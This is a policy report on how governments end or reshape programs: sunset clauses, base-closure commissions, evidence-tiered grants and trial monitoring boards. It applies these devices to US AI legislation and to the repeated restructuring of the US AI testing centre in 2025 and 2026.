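After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation wider power to demand business records, set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power several times. From 2006, the National Security Agency secretly relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the program, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it could find no case in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The repeated deadlines had not exposed this because the public and many legislators did not know that the power was being used for bulk collection.

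In 2015 Congress replaced the bulk collection of phone records with a narrower program. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of a particular target and the target's contacts. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018 from requests about 11 targets. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the phone records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to hold. It suspended the program in early 2019, before the power was due to expire that December.

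The oversight board published the costs and results in February 2020. The program had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and only one of those led to a new investigation.

The expiry date may have encouraged the NSA to review the program closely, but the cost and the legal trouble were reason enough to stop it. The date clearly did affect whether the NSA kept the legal power to run it. In August 2019, after the program had been suspended, the Trump administration asked Congress to make the power permanent. Congress instead extended it to March 2020. The House then passed a bill that would have ended the phone-records power and renewed several other surveillance powers, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final text. All of these powers lapsed on 15 March 2020, and Congress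 did not restore the phone-records power in the next five years.

The clause removed a power that had produced very little, although Congress never took a final vote on removing it. The same lapse also ended a broader power to demand business records, which the FBI still used and wanted to keep. Because Congress had given several powers the same expiry date, a dispute about some of them ended them all, except in investigations already under way.

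### Chemical plants: a lapse without a verdict

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began with a law Congress passed in 2006 because it was concerned that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal ingredients for explosives. Companies that held certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, approved a security plan for each, and inspected them. By 2023 the program covered about 3,200 sites.

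The program had performed badly at first. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need seven to nine years to clear its backlog of security plans. Congress responded in 2014 by changing the law and giving the program four more years, and later extended it several times. The department cleared most of the backlog. This was a reasonable use of an expiry date, because the fault was poor execution and Congress used renewal to fix it.

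In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years. With only a few days left before the deadline, the Senate could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Senator Rand Paul objected because he wanted the bill to include a measure against duplicate federal programs. The program's legal authority expired on 28 July, and two years later Congress had still not restored it.

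Paul's concern had some basis. GAO had reported in 2021 that the program overlapped with other federal rules on chemical safety and security. No one had shown that the program made an attack less likely, and in 2018 GAO had criticised the department for not measuring how much its inspections reduced the sites' vulnerability. But none of this was a finding that the program had failed, and overlap would normally be a reason to merge programs. No official review had recommended ending the program.

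Some of the work stopped immediately. Companies had been sending the department about 9,000 names a month to check against the government's terrorist watchlist. Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month, and the department said that more than a third of inspections found at least one security gap. At that rate, the lapse cancelled more than 600 visits a year that would have found a gap. Companies may have fixed some of the gaps anyway, and most would never have led to an attack. Still, the lapse plausibly ended a program that worked, though this is hard to check without the inspectors.

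Both programs had sunset clauses, but the evidence against them was very different. An independent board with access to secret records had examined the phone program and published its costs and results. The chemical program lapsed because Congress left the vote too late. A sunset clause ends a program that isn't renewed, whatever the reason. If anything, it is more dangerous for a quiet program with broad support, because leaders assume that renewal will be easy and schedule it for the last week.

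### Expiry dates in American AI bills

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft. Three of its main provisions would expire three years after it became law:

- a legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute;
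- a duty on large developers to have licensed private organisations audit their handling of catastrophic risks;
- a ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists several other provisions that would end after three years, including the duty on developers to publish their safety plans. By contrast, a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks would run until 2035 under the draft. That law lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

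All three clauses are simple expiry provisions. CAISI would have to send Congress a yearly report describing any goals and metrics it used to judge its own work, but the clauses don't name an evaluator or set a standard for renewal.

Expiry would also affect each provision differently. CAISI already exists inside the Commerce Department without such a law, so the department could presumably go back to running it as it does now if Congress still funded it. The audits would be more vulnerable, because companies would no longer have a federal duty to undergo them. The states would regain their power to regulate AI development.

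*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, explained that the draft was for comment. Its sponsors have since put major parts of it into separate bills. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) covers the testing centre and, as drafted for introduction, gives it five years instead of three. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It authorises $20 million a year, twice the most that CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026 but a fifth of the $100 million in the June draft. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the larger sum, then withdrew it. The bill authorises money through fiscal 2032, but if it became law in early 2027, the centre's legal basis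 would expire partway through that fiscal year.

The audits and the limits on state law moved to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that the bill grew out of the June draft. The three-year limit seems to be gone, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no expiry date for the Act, its audits or its limits on state law.

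The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does use expiry on a smaller scale, for emergency orders. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development or use after deciding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it early if the developer met them. Tying expiry to evidence suits an emergency order because the question is narrow and the Secretary has a duty to answer it before the deadline.

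None of these bills had become law by the autumn. As of 17 September, the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that month listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees in July. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

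Losing the three-year limit matters most for state law. The restrictions on states were the most disputed part of the June draft, and Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp wrote that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because it overrode so much state law.

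An expiry date limits that harm. Under the draft, the states could have regulated again after three years if the federal audits proved useless. The FRONTIER Act blocks a narrower set of state rules, covering transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but the states could regulate these areas again only if Congress changed the law. Until then, if Congress cut the federal budget for supervising auditors, federal oversight would be weak and there would be no state oversight to replace it.

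### Whether three years is long enough

The case for short expiry dates is strongest where a law depends on facts that change quickly. Frazier's example is an American rule that requires truck drivers to put warning triangles on the road when they stop. The rule made sense until companies built driverless trucks. Replacing the triangles with warning lights would be simple, but regulators have not approved the change, and some unions want to keep the rule.

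AI laws can go out of date in the same way. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, neither will cover those models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. An expiry date would at least force Congress to revisit the law.

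The Cato Institute makes the opposite case. It generally likes the June draft, but its greatest concern is that Congress would build a complicated system and then let most of it unwind after three years, depending on the politics of the moment. The draft's timetable gives some support to this objection:

| Months after the law passes | What happens under the June draft |
|---|---|
| 2 | Deadline to establish the centre |
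| 5 | Deadline to appoint its director |
| 6 | Deadline to set up confidential reporting of safety incidents |
| 12 | Deadline for large developers to publish safety plans; audits begin |
| 18, 24 and 30 | Further audits |
| 36 | The centre's legal basis, the audit duty and the limits on state law expire |

Congress would need to start work on renewal about a year before the deadline to avoid a rush. By then, auditors would have completed two or three rounds, and the first would have revealed mostly startup problems. New regulators also often run late. Frazier notes that California's privacy agency fell behind its legal deadlines for writing rules. A six-month delay here would leave Congress with one or two rounds of audits to judge.

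Three years is long enough to judge the auditors' detection rate if someone plans seeded tests at the beginning, because an institute could run enough of them in a few months. It is far too short to judge the law by its effect on disasters, since three years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law works.

Short periods also mean more votes. Suppose a legislature renews a working program 95% of the time and a useless one 70% of the time. With a single vote after 12 years, 95% of the working programs and 70% of the useless ones survive. With a vote every three years, 81% of the working programs survive all four votes (0.95^4), as do 24% of the useless ones (0.7^4). Ending more useless programs might justify losing some working ones. But if legislators can't tell the two kinds apart and renew everything 95% of the time, four votes end 19% of each kind, compared with 5%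 for a single vote. Frequent expiry is worth having only when legislators have good evidence and use it, and the record of Texas and of Congress gives little reason to assume either.

An expiry date also makes an institution harder to build. CAISI would compete with AI companies for specialists, and an applicant in the second year would know that the centre's legal basis might disappear in the third. Developers unsure whether the audit requirement will last also have less reason to build good internal systems for it, so the audits may look worse than they would under a permanent law.

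These problems are less serious for the limits on state law, which need no laboratory or staff. Congress would be better off if the testing centre outlasted the audit requirement, because the centre would receive the audit reports and employ many of the people able to interpret them. The five years in the AI Security and Innovation Act are an improvement for that reason. Separate dates would also make it harder for one side to block the renewal of one provision in order to win concessions on another. Under the June draft, companies that wanted to keep the limits on state law and campaigners who wanted to keep the audits would face the same deadline. They could agree to renew both without asking whether the audits worked, or fail to agree and lose both.

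Congress could also start the three-year period later. Frazier recommends "sunrise clauses", which keep a law from taking effect until the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. If the period began with the first completed audit instead of the day the law passed, Congress would have at least one more year of results.

Frazier suggests that university law centres could evaluate AI laws before they come up for renewal. The centres would need access to the audits. Under the June draft, auditors deliver their reports to CAISI's director, the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI publishes summaries of the combined findings. Outsiders would learn more under the FRONTIER Act, which requires the largest developers to publish each assessment within 30 days, with sensitive material removed. It also requires GAO to report every year on whether the auditors are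 independent of the AI industry. Those reports would be useful in a renewal debate, but the act doesn't schedule one.

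## Commissions, package votes and funding tied to results

An expiry date makes legislators vote on a program, but the program's defenders can still lobby them. Other methods give part of the decision to people with less to gain from keeping the program. The best known is the process the United States uses to close military bases.

### Closing military bases

During the 1960s and 1970s the US Department of Defense closed many bases left over from the Second World War, amid accusations of political favouritism. In 1977 Congress required the department to study and report on each major closure first. Opponents could challenge the studies in court, and closures of large bases effectively stopped. In May 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci set up a commission to restart closures, without waiting for Congress. Congress then passed a law that let the commission's closures go ahead, but only as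 a complete list. *BRAC History*, an article in the *Journal of Defense Communities*, describes this "all-or-nothing" rule as a compromise that both Congress and the executive could accept.

The process became known as Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), where realignment means moving units or work between bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) sets out the steps. In the 2005 round they were:

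1. Congress wrote the selection criteria into law. Military value came first, ahead of costs and savings, the local economy and the environment.
2. The department drew up a 20-year plan for its forces, an inventory of its property and a list of bases to close or realign. GAO reviewed the data.
3. The president appointed a nine-member commission after consulting congressional leaders. It held open hearings and visited bases, and could change the list where the department had departed substantially from its force plan or the criteria.
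4. The president could accept the commission's list or send it back, but could not drop individual bases. If the president never sent a list to Congress, the round ended.
5. Congress had 45 days to reject the entire list by passing a joint resolution. Otherwise the department had to start the closures within two years and finish within six.

The package vote deals with organised local defenders. A member of Congress will fight hard for a base at home, and other members will help in return for the same favour later. They can't make that trade if they can't amend the list. Suppose a list closes bases in 40 of the 435 House districts. Forty members have a strong reason to reject it, but the other 395 know that rejecting it could put their own bases at risk in the next round.

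The final step reverses the legal default, so a closure goes ahead unless it is blocked. If three bodies must all agree to block it, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the closure goes ahead 87.5% of the time. Opponents of a base list face worse odds, because a joint resolution needs either the signature of a president who has just approved the list or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2005 Representative Ray LaHood introduced a resolution five days after the president submitted the list, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2005), but it never became law.

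The process also helps legislators avoid blame, because they can vote against the list, tell voters so, and let the closures happen anyway. The affected towns still lose jobs, so Congress amended the law several times to help them adjust. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, a history of the rounds up to 1995, found that many towns, though not all, seemed to be successfully replacing the jobs and reusing the land.

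Congress authorised rounds of base closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. These rounds marked 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, according to *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025). On average, each round cut the Defense Department's infrastructure by about 5%, measured by replacement cost. There had been almost no large closures in the decade before the first round, so these results are strong evidence that the process overcame the political obstacles.

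The evidence on savings is weaker. By fiscal 2020 the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, more than the $43 billion the commissions initially estimated, partly because of the cost of cleaning up polluted land. The department says the closures save $12 billion a year. GAO concluded in 2022 that the estimates behind this figure were probably no longer valid, and the department admitted that it lacked complete records of how it had calculated them. The closures would repay their cost in less than six years if they saved $12 billion a year, but would take more than 21 years if they saved a quarter of that.

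The 2005 round went furthest over budget. Its one-time costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, and 14 of the 182 recommendations accounted for 72% of the increase, according to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012). The expected net saving over 20 years fell from nearly $36 billion to about $10 billion. Nextgov's *BRAC bleeding DOD by the billions* (2012) reported that more than half of the recommendations were likely to cost more than they saved. Saving money was less of a priority than in earlier rounds because the department also wanted to reorganise its forces.

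The commission had caught one large error in the department's forecast of $49 billion in net savings, which partly counted the pay of service members who would only move to other jobs. The independent commission had taken over much of the decision, but it still relied on the department for most of the evidence, including what each move would require. Construction cost $24.5 billion instead of $13.2 billion, mostly because those requirements were incomplete. GAO considered the cost model itself reasonable for comparing options.

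There has been no round of base closures since 2005. The law authorising the process expired in 2006, so a new round needs a new act of Congress, and the bases stay open if Congress does nothing. The Defense Department asked for a round in every budget request for fiscal 2013 to 2018, but stopped asking after Congress refused each time.

The disappointing savings and poor evidence that there was much left to close probably made Congress more reluctant. In 2017 the department reported that 22% of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on. A 2020 report using a new method explained why such totals mislead. If a base has 14 battalion headquarters and each building is 20% empty, the total spare space is enough for nearly three more battalions, but no single building has room for another one. The first four rounds also took place while the armed forces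 were shrinking after the Cold War, and they were no longer shrinking in 2005.

A closure commission for AI oversight would lack several things that made BRAC work. The Defense Department had hundreds of bases to compare and wanted to close some of them, while a country may have one AI safety institute and a few legal duties. If a package contains only three programs, the defenders of each can easily join forces. A base's units can usually move to another base, but a closed institute's testers may have nowhere comparable to go. Governments also have no agreed equivalent of BRAC's 20-year force plan to show how much testing they need.

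### Grants that grow with the evidence

Funders can avoid some difficult closures by keeping programs small until there is evidence that they work. The US Department of Education did this with its Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which made 172 grants worth $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2016. Goodson, McCormick and colleagues reviewed the results in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (2024).

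The fund had three tiers of grants. Development grants paid for new ideas with little or no evidence. Validation and Scale-up grants paid to expand projects that already had supporting evidence, and the largest grants required the most evidence. Education Week (2018) reported that Development grants were worth $2 million to $5 million, Validation grants up to $30 million and Scale-up grants $50 million. The limits were lower in the 2011 competition, at $3 million, $15 million and $25 million (Education Week, 2011). Every project had to pay for an independent evaluation.

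| Tier | Grants awarded | Evaluations with a positive effect and no negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 115 | 15% |
| Validation | 46 | 48% |
| Scale-up | 11 | 56% |

Only 39 of the 148 completed evaluations (26%) found at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no harm. The real success rate may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers had no sufficiently rigorous findings about students for 37 of the 148 projects. Without those 37, the share rises to about 35%. Nearly all of them were Development projects, but even when they are excluded, just under a quarter of Development projects succeeded. The tiers therefore seem to have directed the larger sums to better projects. But larger trials are also more likely to detect a real effect, which could explain part of the difference.

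The main advantage was that failed projects cost less. Development grants averaged about $3.4 million, while the two larger kinds averaged about $18 million. If the department had funded all 115 Development projects at the higher figure, it would have spent $2.1 billion instead of $387 million, and most would still have shown no benefit.

It is less clear how often projects lost funding because of a poor result. Goodson and colleagues examined the quality of the evaluations and the effects on students, but not what each project received afterwards. In 109 cases, the project had no clear success from its evaluation to cite when applying for more money. Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere, and others may never have asked for more. The rule controlled access to larger grants and did not automatically end a project after a null result. It still gave evidence a more direct role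 than PART did, the White House rating system whose scores Congress could ignore when it set budgets.

### Boards that can stop a clinical trial

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board. Its members usually include doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. They should have no financial stake in the result and no role in running the trial.

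In a typical blinded trial, the patients and their doctors do not know who is receiving the drug. The board sees the results for each group, but the sponsor paying for the trial does not. A separate statistician prepares the comparison, and the board discusses it in private. The board then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the figures. The sponsor makes the final decision, but would find it hard to defend ignoring a warning that patients were dying.

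In 1989 the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs that doctors were already prescribing after heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors expected this to prevent sudden deaths. By the final analysis, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Without the placebo group, each death would have looked like an ordinary result of heart disease.

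A monitoring board sees the underlying results before the people with an interest in them do, which solves the problem that weakened the 2005 base closures. The expert panel on SPOT, the airport behaviour-detection program, never saw the data. An oversight program could send the results of seeded tests directly to an outside board, with a stopping rule agreed in advance. The board would still need enough tests to judge the program, and it could not observe disasters the program had prevented.

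### Behn's advice and the Massachusetts reform schools

Robert Behn, a policy scholar, wrote twelve hints for officials who have already decided to close a program. The book *Terminating Public Programs* lists the hints and tests them on Tennessee's health insurance program. Before writing the hints, Behn had studied one of the most complete closures on record, in which Massachusetts emptied its reform schools for young offenders. That case therefore illustrates them well but is not an independent test of them.

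Jerome Miller took over Massachusetts' youth corrections department in October 1969, after several official investigations had criticised its schools. He first tried to make the schools more humane, but many staff resisted. *Closing Massachusetts' Training Schools* (Mendel, 2013) recounts that escapes rose and that Miller suspected staff of sabotage. One supervisor locked two boys in a basement cage and drove off with the keys. Miller concluded that the staff would outlast any reform, and decided to close the schools.

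| Behn's hint | What happened in Massachusetts |
|---|---|
| Don't test the idea in public first | Miller announced one closure nine months early, met fires, escapes and extra admissions from hostile judges, and had to cancel it. Miller announced no more closures that year. |
| Widen the group that supports closure | Miller took boys from the schools to civic meetings and television studios. |
| Draw attention to the program's harm | A student went undercover in a detention centre, and Miller gave the press the resulting account of beatings. |
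| Use shifts in ideology | Researchers and lawyers were already questioning such schools. |
| Prevent a compromise | Miller presented the schools as impossible to reform. |
| Bring in an outsider | Miller came from a university in Ohio. |
| Avoid votes in the legislature | Miller used an existing power to place young people elsewhere and never asked for permission to close the schools. |
| Respect the legislature's powers | Miller often didn't, and used a school's budget to open a camp that legislators had refused to fund. |
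| Accept higher costs at first | The state paid for empty schools and new programs at the same time. |
| Compensate the losers | Staff stayed on the payroll, and some moved to the new programs. |
| Promote the replacement, not the closure | Miller promised care in the community. |
| End only what is necessary | The department survived, with a few secure places for dangerous offenders. |

The state closed the schools quickly. In January 1972 a line of cars took young people from the Lyman School, the state's oldest, to the University of Massachusetts, where students helped find them places to live. Staff at Lyman had heard months earlier that the school would close, but did not believe it. *Radical Correctional Reform* (Ohlin, Coates and Miller, 1974) reports that they had carefully rebuilt a burned cottage and were waiting at its door for new residents when the cars arrived. The number of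 young people in correctional confinement fell from 833 in 1968 to 132 in 1974. By this report's definitions, the state terminated the schools but restructured youth corrections, because private agencies took over much of the work.

Compensation was especially important because the staff had friends in the legislature. Miller did not dismiss them or formally close the buildings, so many continued to report for work at empty schools. The state sent no dismissal notices until December 1974. Keeping them employed was expensive, but it gave the people with the most to lose less reason to fight immediately. Severance that costs more than a year of a program's budget can still be worth paying if it prevents a campaign that would keep the program running for years.

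Moving quickly also caused harm. Miller closed schools before enough alternatives existed. The state paid the new providers so late that some smaller ones faced bankruptcy, and one group home fed its residents only once a day to save money. Ohlin and colleagues saw ample justification both for the charge of mismanagement and for Miller's reply that waiting would have delayed better services for years.

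The early results were inconclusive. Young people leaving the new programs in 1974 reoffended slightly more than those who had left the schools in 1968, but the earlier group included fewer serious offenders. A study of those released in 1984 and 1985 was more favourable, finding that Massachusetts had reincarcerated 26% of them within three years, compared with 35% to 65% in four other states. Mendel, writing for a foundation that campaigns against locking up young offenders, considers the reform vindicated. But a state that locks up fewer offenders will also reincarcerate fewer of them, even if they commit as many crimes. Massachusetts also closed all the schools so quickly that no similar group in the state was still attending them, and such a group would have made a much better comparison.

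Most of Behn's hints, such as secrecy, bringing in an outsider and telling stories of harm, would work just as well against a good program. Avoiding votes also removes a chance for others to notice a mistake. In Massachusetts, years of investigations had produced the evidence against the schools before Miller closed them. Without that evidence, the same tactics would mainly help a determined official make the second error, ending a program that works.

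### Rewarding agencies for ending their own failures

One way to create the internal incentives DeLeon proposed is to let an agency keep some of the money it saves by ending a bad program, but the reward may have to be large.

Suppose an agency runs a failing $50 million program, cares only about its budget over the next three years, and thinks there is a 4% chance each year that someone else will close the program and take the money. If it says nothing, it can expect to keep about $138 million of a possible $150 million. It will end the program voluntarily only if it can keep at least 92% of the savings. If the annual chance of outside closure is 50%, it can expect to keep only about $44 million by saying nothing, so 29% of the savings would be enough. Letting agencies keep a share of the savings therefore works much better when they face a real threat of closure.

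They can also encourage an agency's leaders to end a useful but dull program to pay for something they prefer, so someone outside the agency should still check the evidence. TSA's closure of SPOT fits DeLeon's idea fairly well, because the agency kept the program's staff and money for other screening work.

Massachusetts had no such reward. The legislature tied almost the whole budget to the schools, so emptying one did not free money for its replacement. Federal grants paid for the alternatives. Joe Leavey, who succeeded Miller, recalled in Youth Today's *Learning from Massachusetts' Juvenile Justice Experiment* (2011) that the grants let the department do things "the legislature would never have let us do". But they did not reward anyone for admitting failure, and Miller seems to have acted mainly from conviction. This fits DeLeon's later conclusion, in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*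 (1982), that ideology matters more in terminations than cost or inefficiency.

Mendel writes that Miller left for a job in Illinois in January 1973, but according to the Justice Department's abstract of Miller's memoir, *Last One Over the Wall* (1991), he was forced to resign over the closures.

### Who judges, what happens by default and who pays

| Device | Who judges | What happens if nobody objects or acts | Who bears the main cost |
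|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure commission | Independent commissioners, using the department's data | Bases close once the president has sent Congress the list | The defence budget, and towns that lose jobs |
| Tiered grants | Independent evaluators, then the funder | The project gets no larger grant | The funder, though each early failure is cheap |
| Trial monitoring board | Outside experts advise and the sponsor decides | The trial continues as planned | The sponsor |
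| Behn's approach | The official who wants the closure | The program continues | Taxpayers, and any staff who get no compensation |
| Rewarded self-termination | The agency itself | The program continues | The treasury, which gives up some of the savings |

The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. After an inconclusive result, a trial continues, but an i3 project has no new success to support a bid for a larger grant. As in the base closure process, an agency under sunset review closes unless legislators act. Programs meant to prevent rare disasters will often produce inconclusive evidence, so whoever chooses the default may in practice decide whether the program survives.

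## Ending or reshaping an AI safety institute

No law sets out the duties of the US government's AI testing centre, so officials can reshape it without a vote in Congress. Between June 2025 and November 2026 they renamed it twice, removed one director, limited what it could publish and drew some of its staff towards the White House. In October 2026 Britain promised its own AI Security Institute (AISI) more money. Whether either government was right depends on what a safety institute should achieve. Its work has several parts, and each can fail while the others succeed.

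### Five kinds of work

The thresholds for failure below are suggestions. A government could choose others, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

| Work | How it should lower risk | What outsiders could observe | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Companies fix dangerous faults before the public gets the model | Share of planted faults the testers find; share of reported faults gone on a retest | Testers miss more than half of the planted faults, or companies leave most reported faults in place |
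| Research on test methods | Other testers find more faults | Old and new methods tried on the same planted faults | The new method finds no more than the old one, or nobody else uses it after two years |
| Advice to government | Ministers act sooner and on better information | Scored forecasts; a record of what ministers knew when they decided | Forecasts no better than guessing, or advice that never affects a decision |
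| Standards | Careless companies copy careful ones | Faults in the same company before and after it adopts the standard | Adopters have as many faults as before |
| Information sharing | A fault found in one model gets fixed in others | Time from discovery to warning; number of recipients who didn't already know | Warnings arrive too late or repeat what everyone knows |

The value of a model test depends heavily on when it finishes. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 (the numbers that make up a trained model) on 16 June 2026. The US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed its assessment 22 days later and published it on 17 July. CAISI (2026) noted that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. Defenders could still learn about the risks from the assessment, but by the time it was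 published attackers could already get the model.

The US and British institutes were quicker with Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They published a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The model also completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Moonshot had the result in time to reconsider releasing the weights, although neither institute could make it do so.

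Counting an institute's papers is an easy but poor way to measure its research on methods. A more useful test would be to plant 40 faults and compare how many the old and new methods find. If the old method found 10 and the new one found 20, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If both found about 10, the new method would have shown no improvement, even if it had been widely cited.

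Advice is harder to judge, because whether ministers follow it doesn't show whether it was good. Forecasts help because they can be checked against what happened. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an adviser who does no better than that over several dozen forecasts is not telling ministers much. AISI expected its hardest hacking range to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. If it had attached a probability to a date, anyone could have scored the forecast, though it would take a series of bad misses to show that AISI forecasts poorly.

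The companies most willing to adopt a voluntary standard probably already do most of what it requires, so comparing them with companies that refuse will make the standard look more effective than it is. Comparing the same company before and after adoption is fairer, though other things may change in the meantime.

### The US centre, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out tasks from an executive order that President Biden had signed the month before, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting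 coordination. NIST's summary of these goals included no numerical measure of success or failure.

Lewis's findings on US agencies would have predicted trouble for the institute because it was young, a Democratic president had created it without a statute, and a Republican took office 14 months later.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The statement did not mention any test of the institute's work, but it did give the centre a more specific list of tasks. The centre would be industry's main contact in government, evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, assess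 foreign models, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

By this report's definitions, that was a restructuring, because testing continued under a changed remit. Carvao (2025) saw it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the centre's attention to security and model evaluation, and said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority. Both readings fit the new list of tasks, which dropped much of the old language about safety but kept the tests most relevant to catastrophe.

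In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave part of the testing to other agencies. According to a letter from a Republican senator to two White House officials (Budd, 2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

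About a week later, reports emerged that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the order had intensified a dispute in Washington over who should assess powerful AI. Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can break into may help an attacker choose which model to use. Senator Budd supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

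The halt was narrower than some later coverage suggested. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists several publications from after June, including the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what its users can do. However, all the model assessments since June are of Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that even for these models the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration had directed the centre in its own AI plan to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate".

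Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director took over as acting head. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place but elsewhere cites reports that the White House had ousted him. Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific reasons for both departures, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports.

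By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably follows from an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA was changing its vocabulary because of the same order, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page NASA has since updated. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A record of only names and official remits would include the October change but not the one in June, which mattered far more.

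On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of the last change, in which three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre, which fits Budd's decision to address the June letter to them.

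In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

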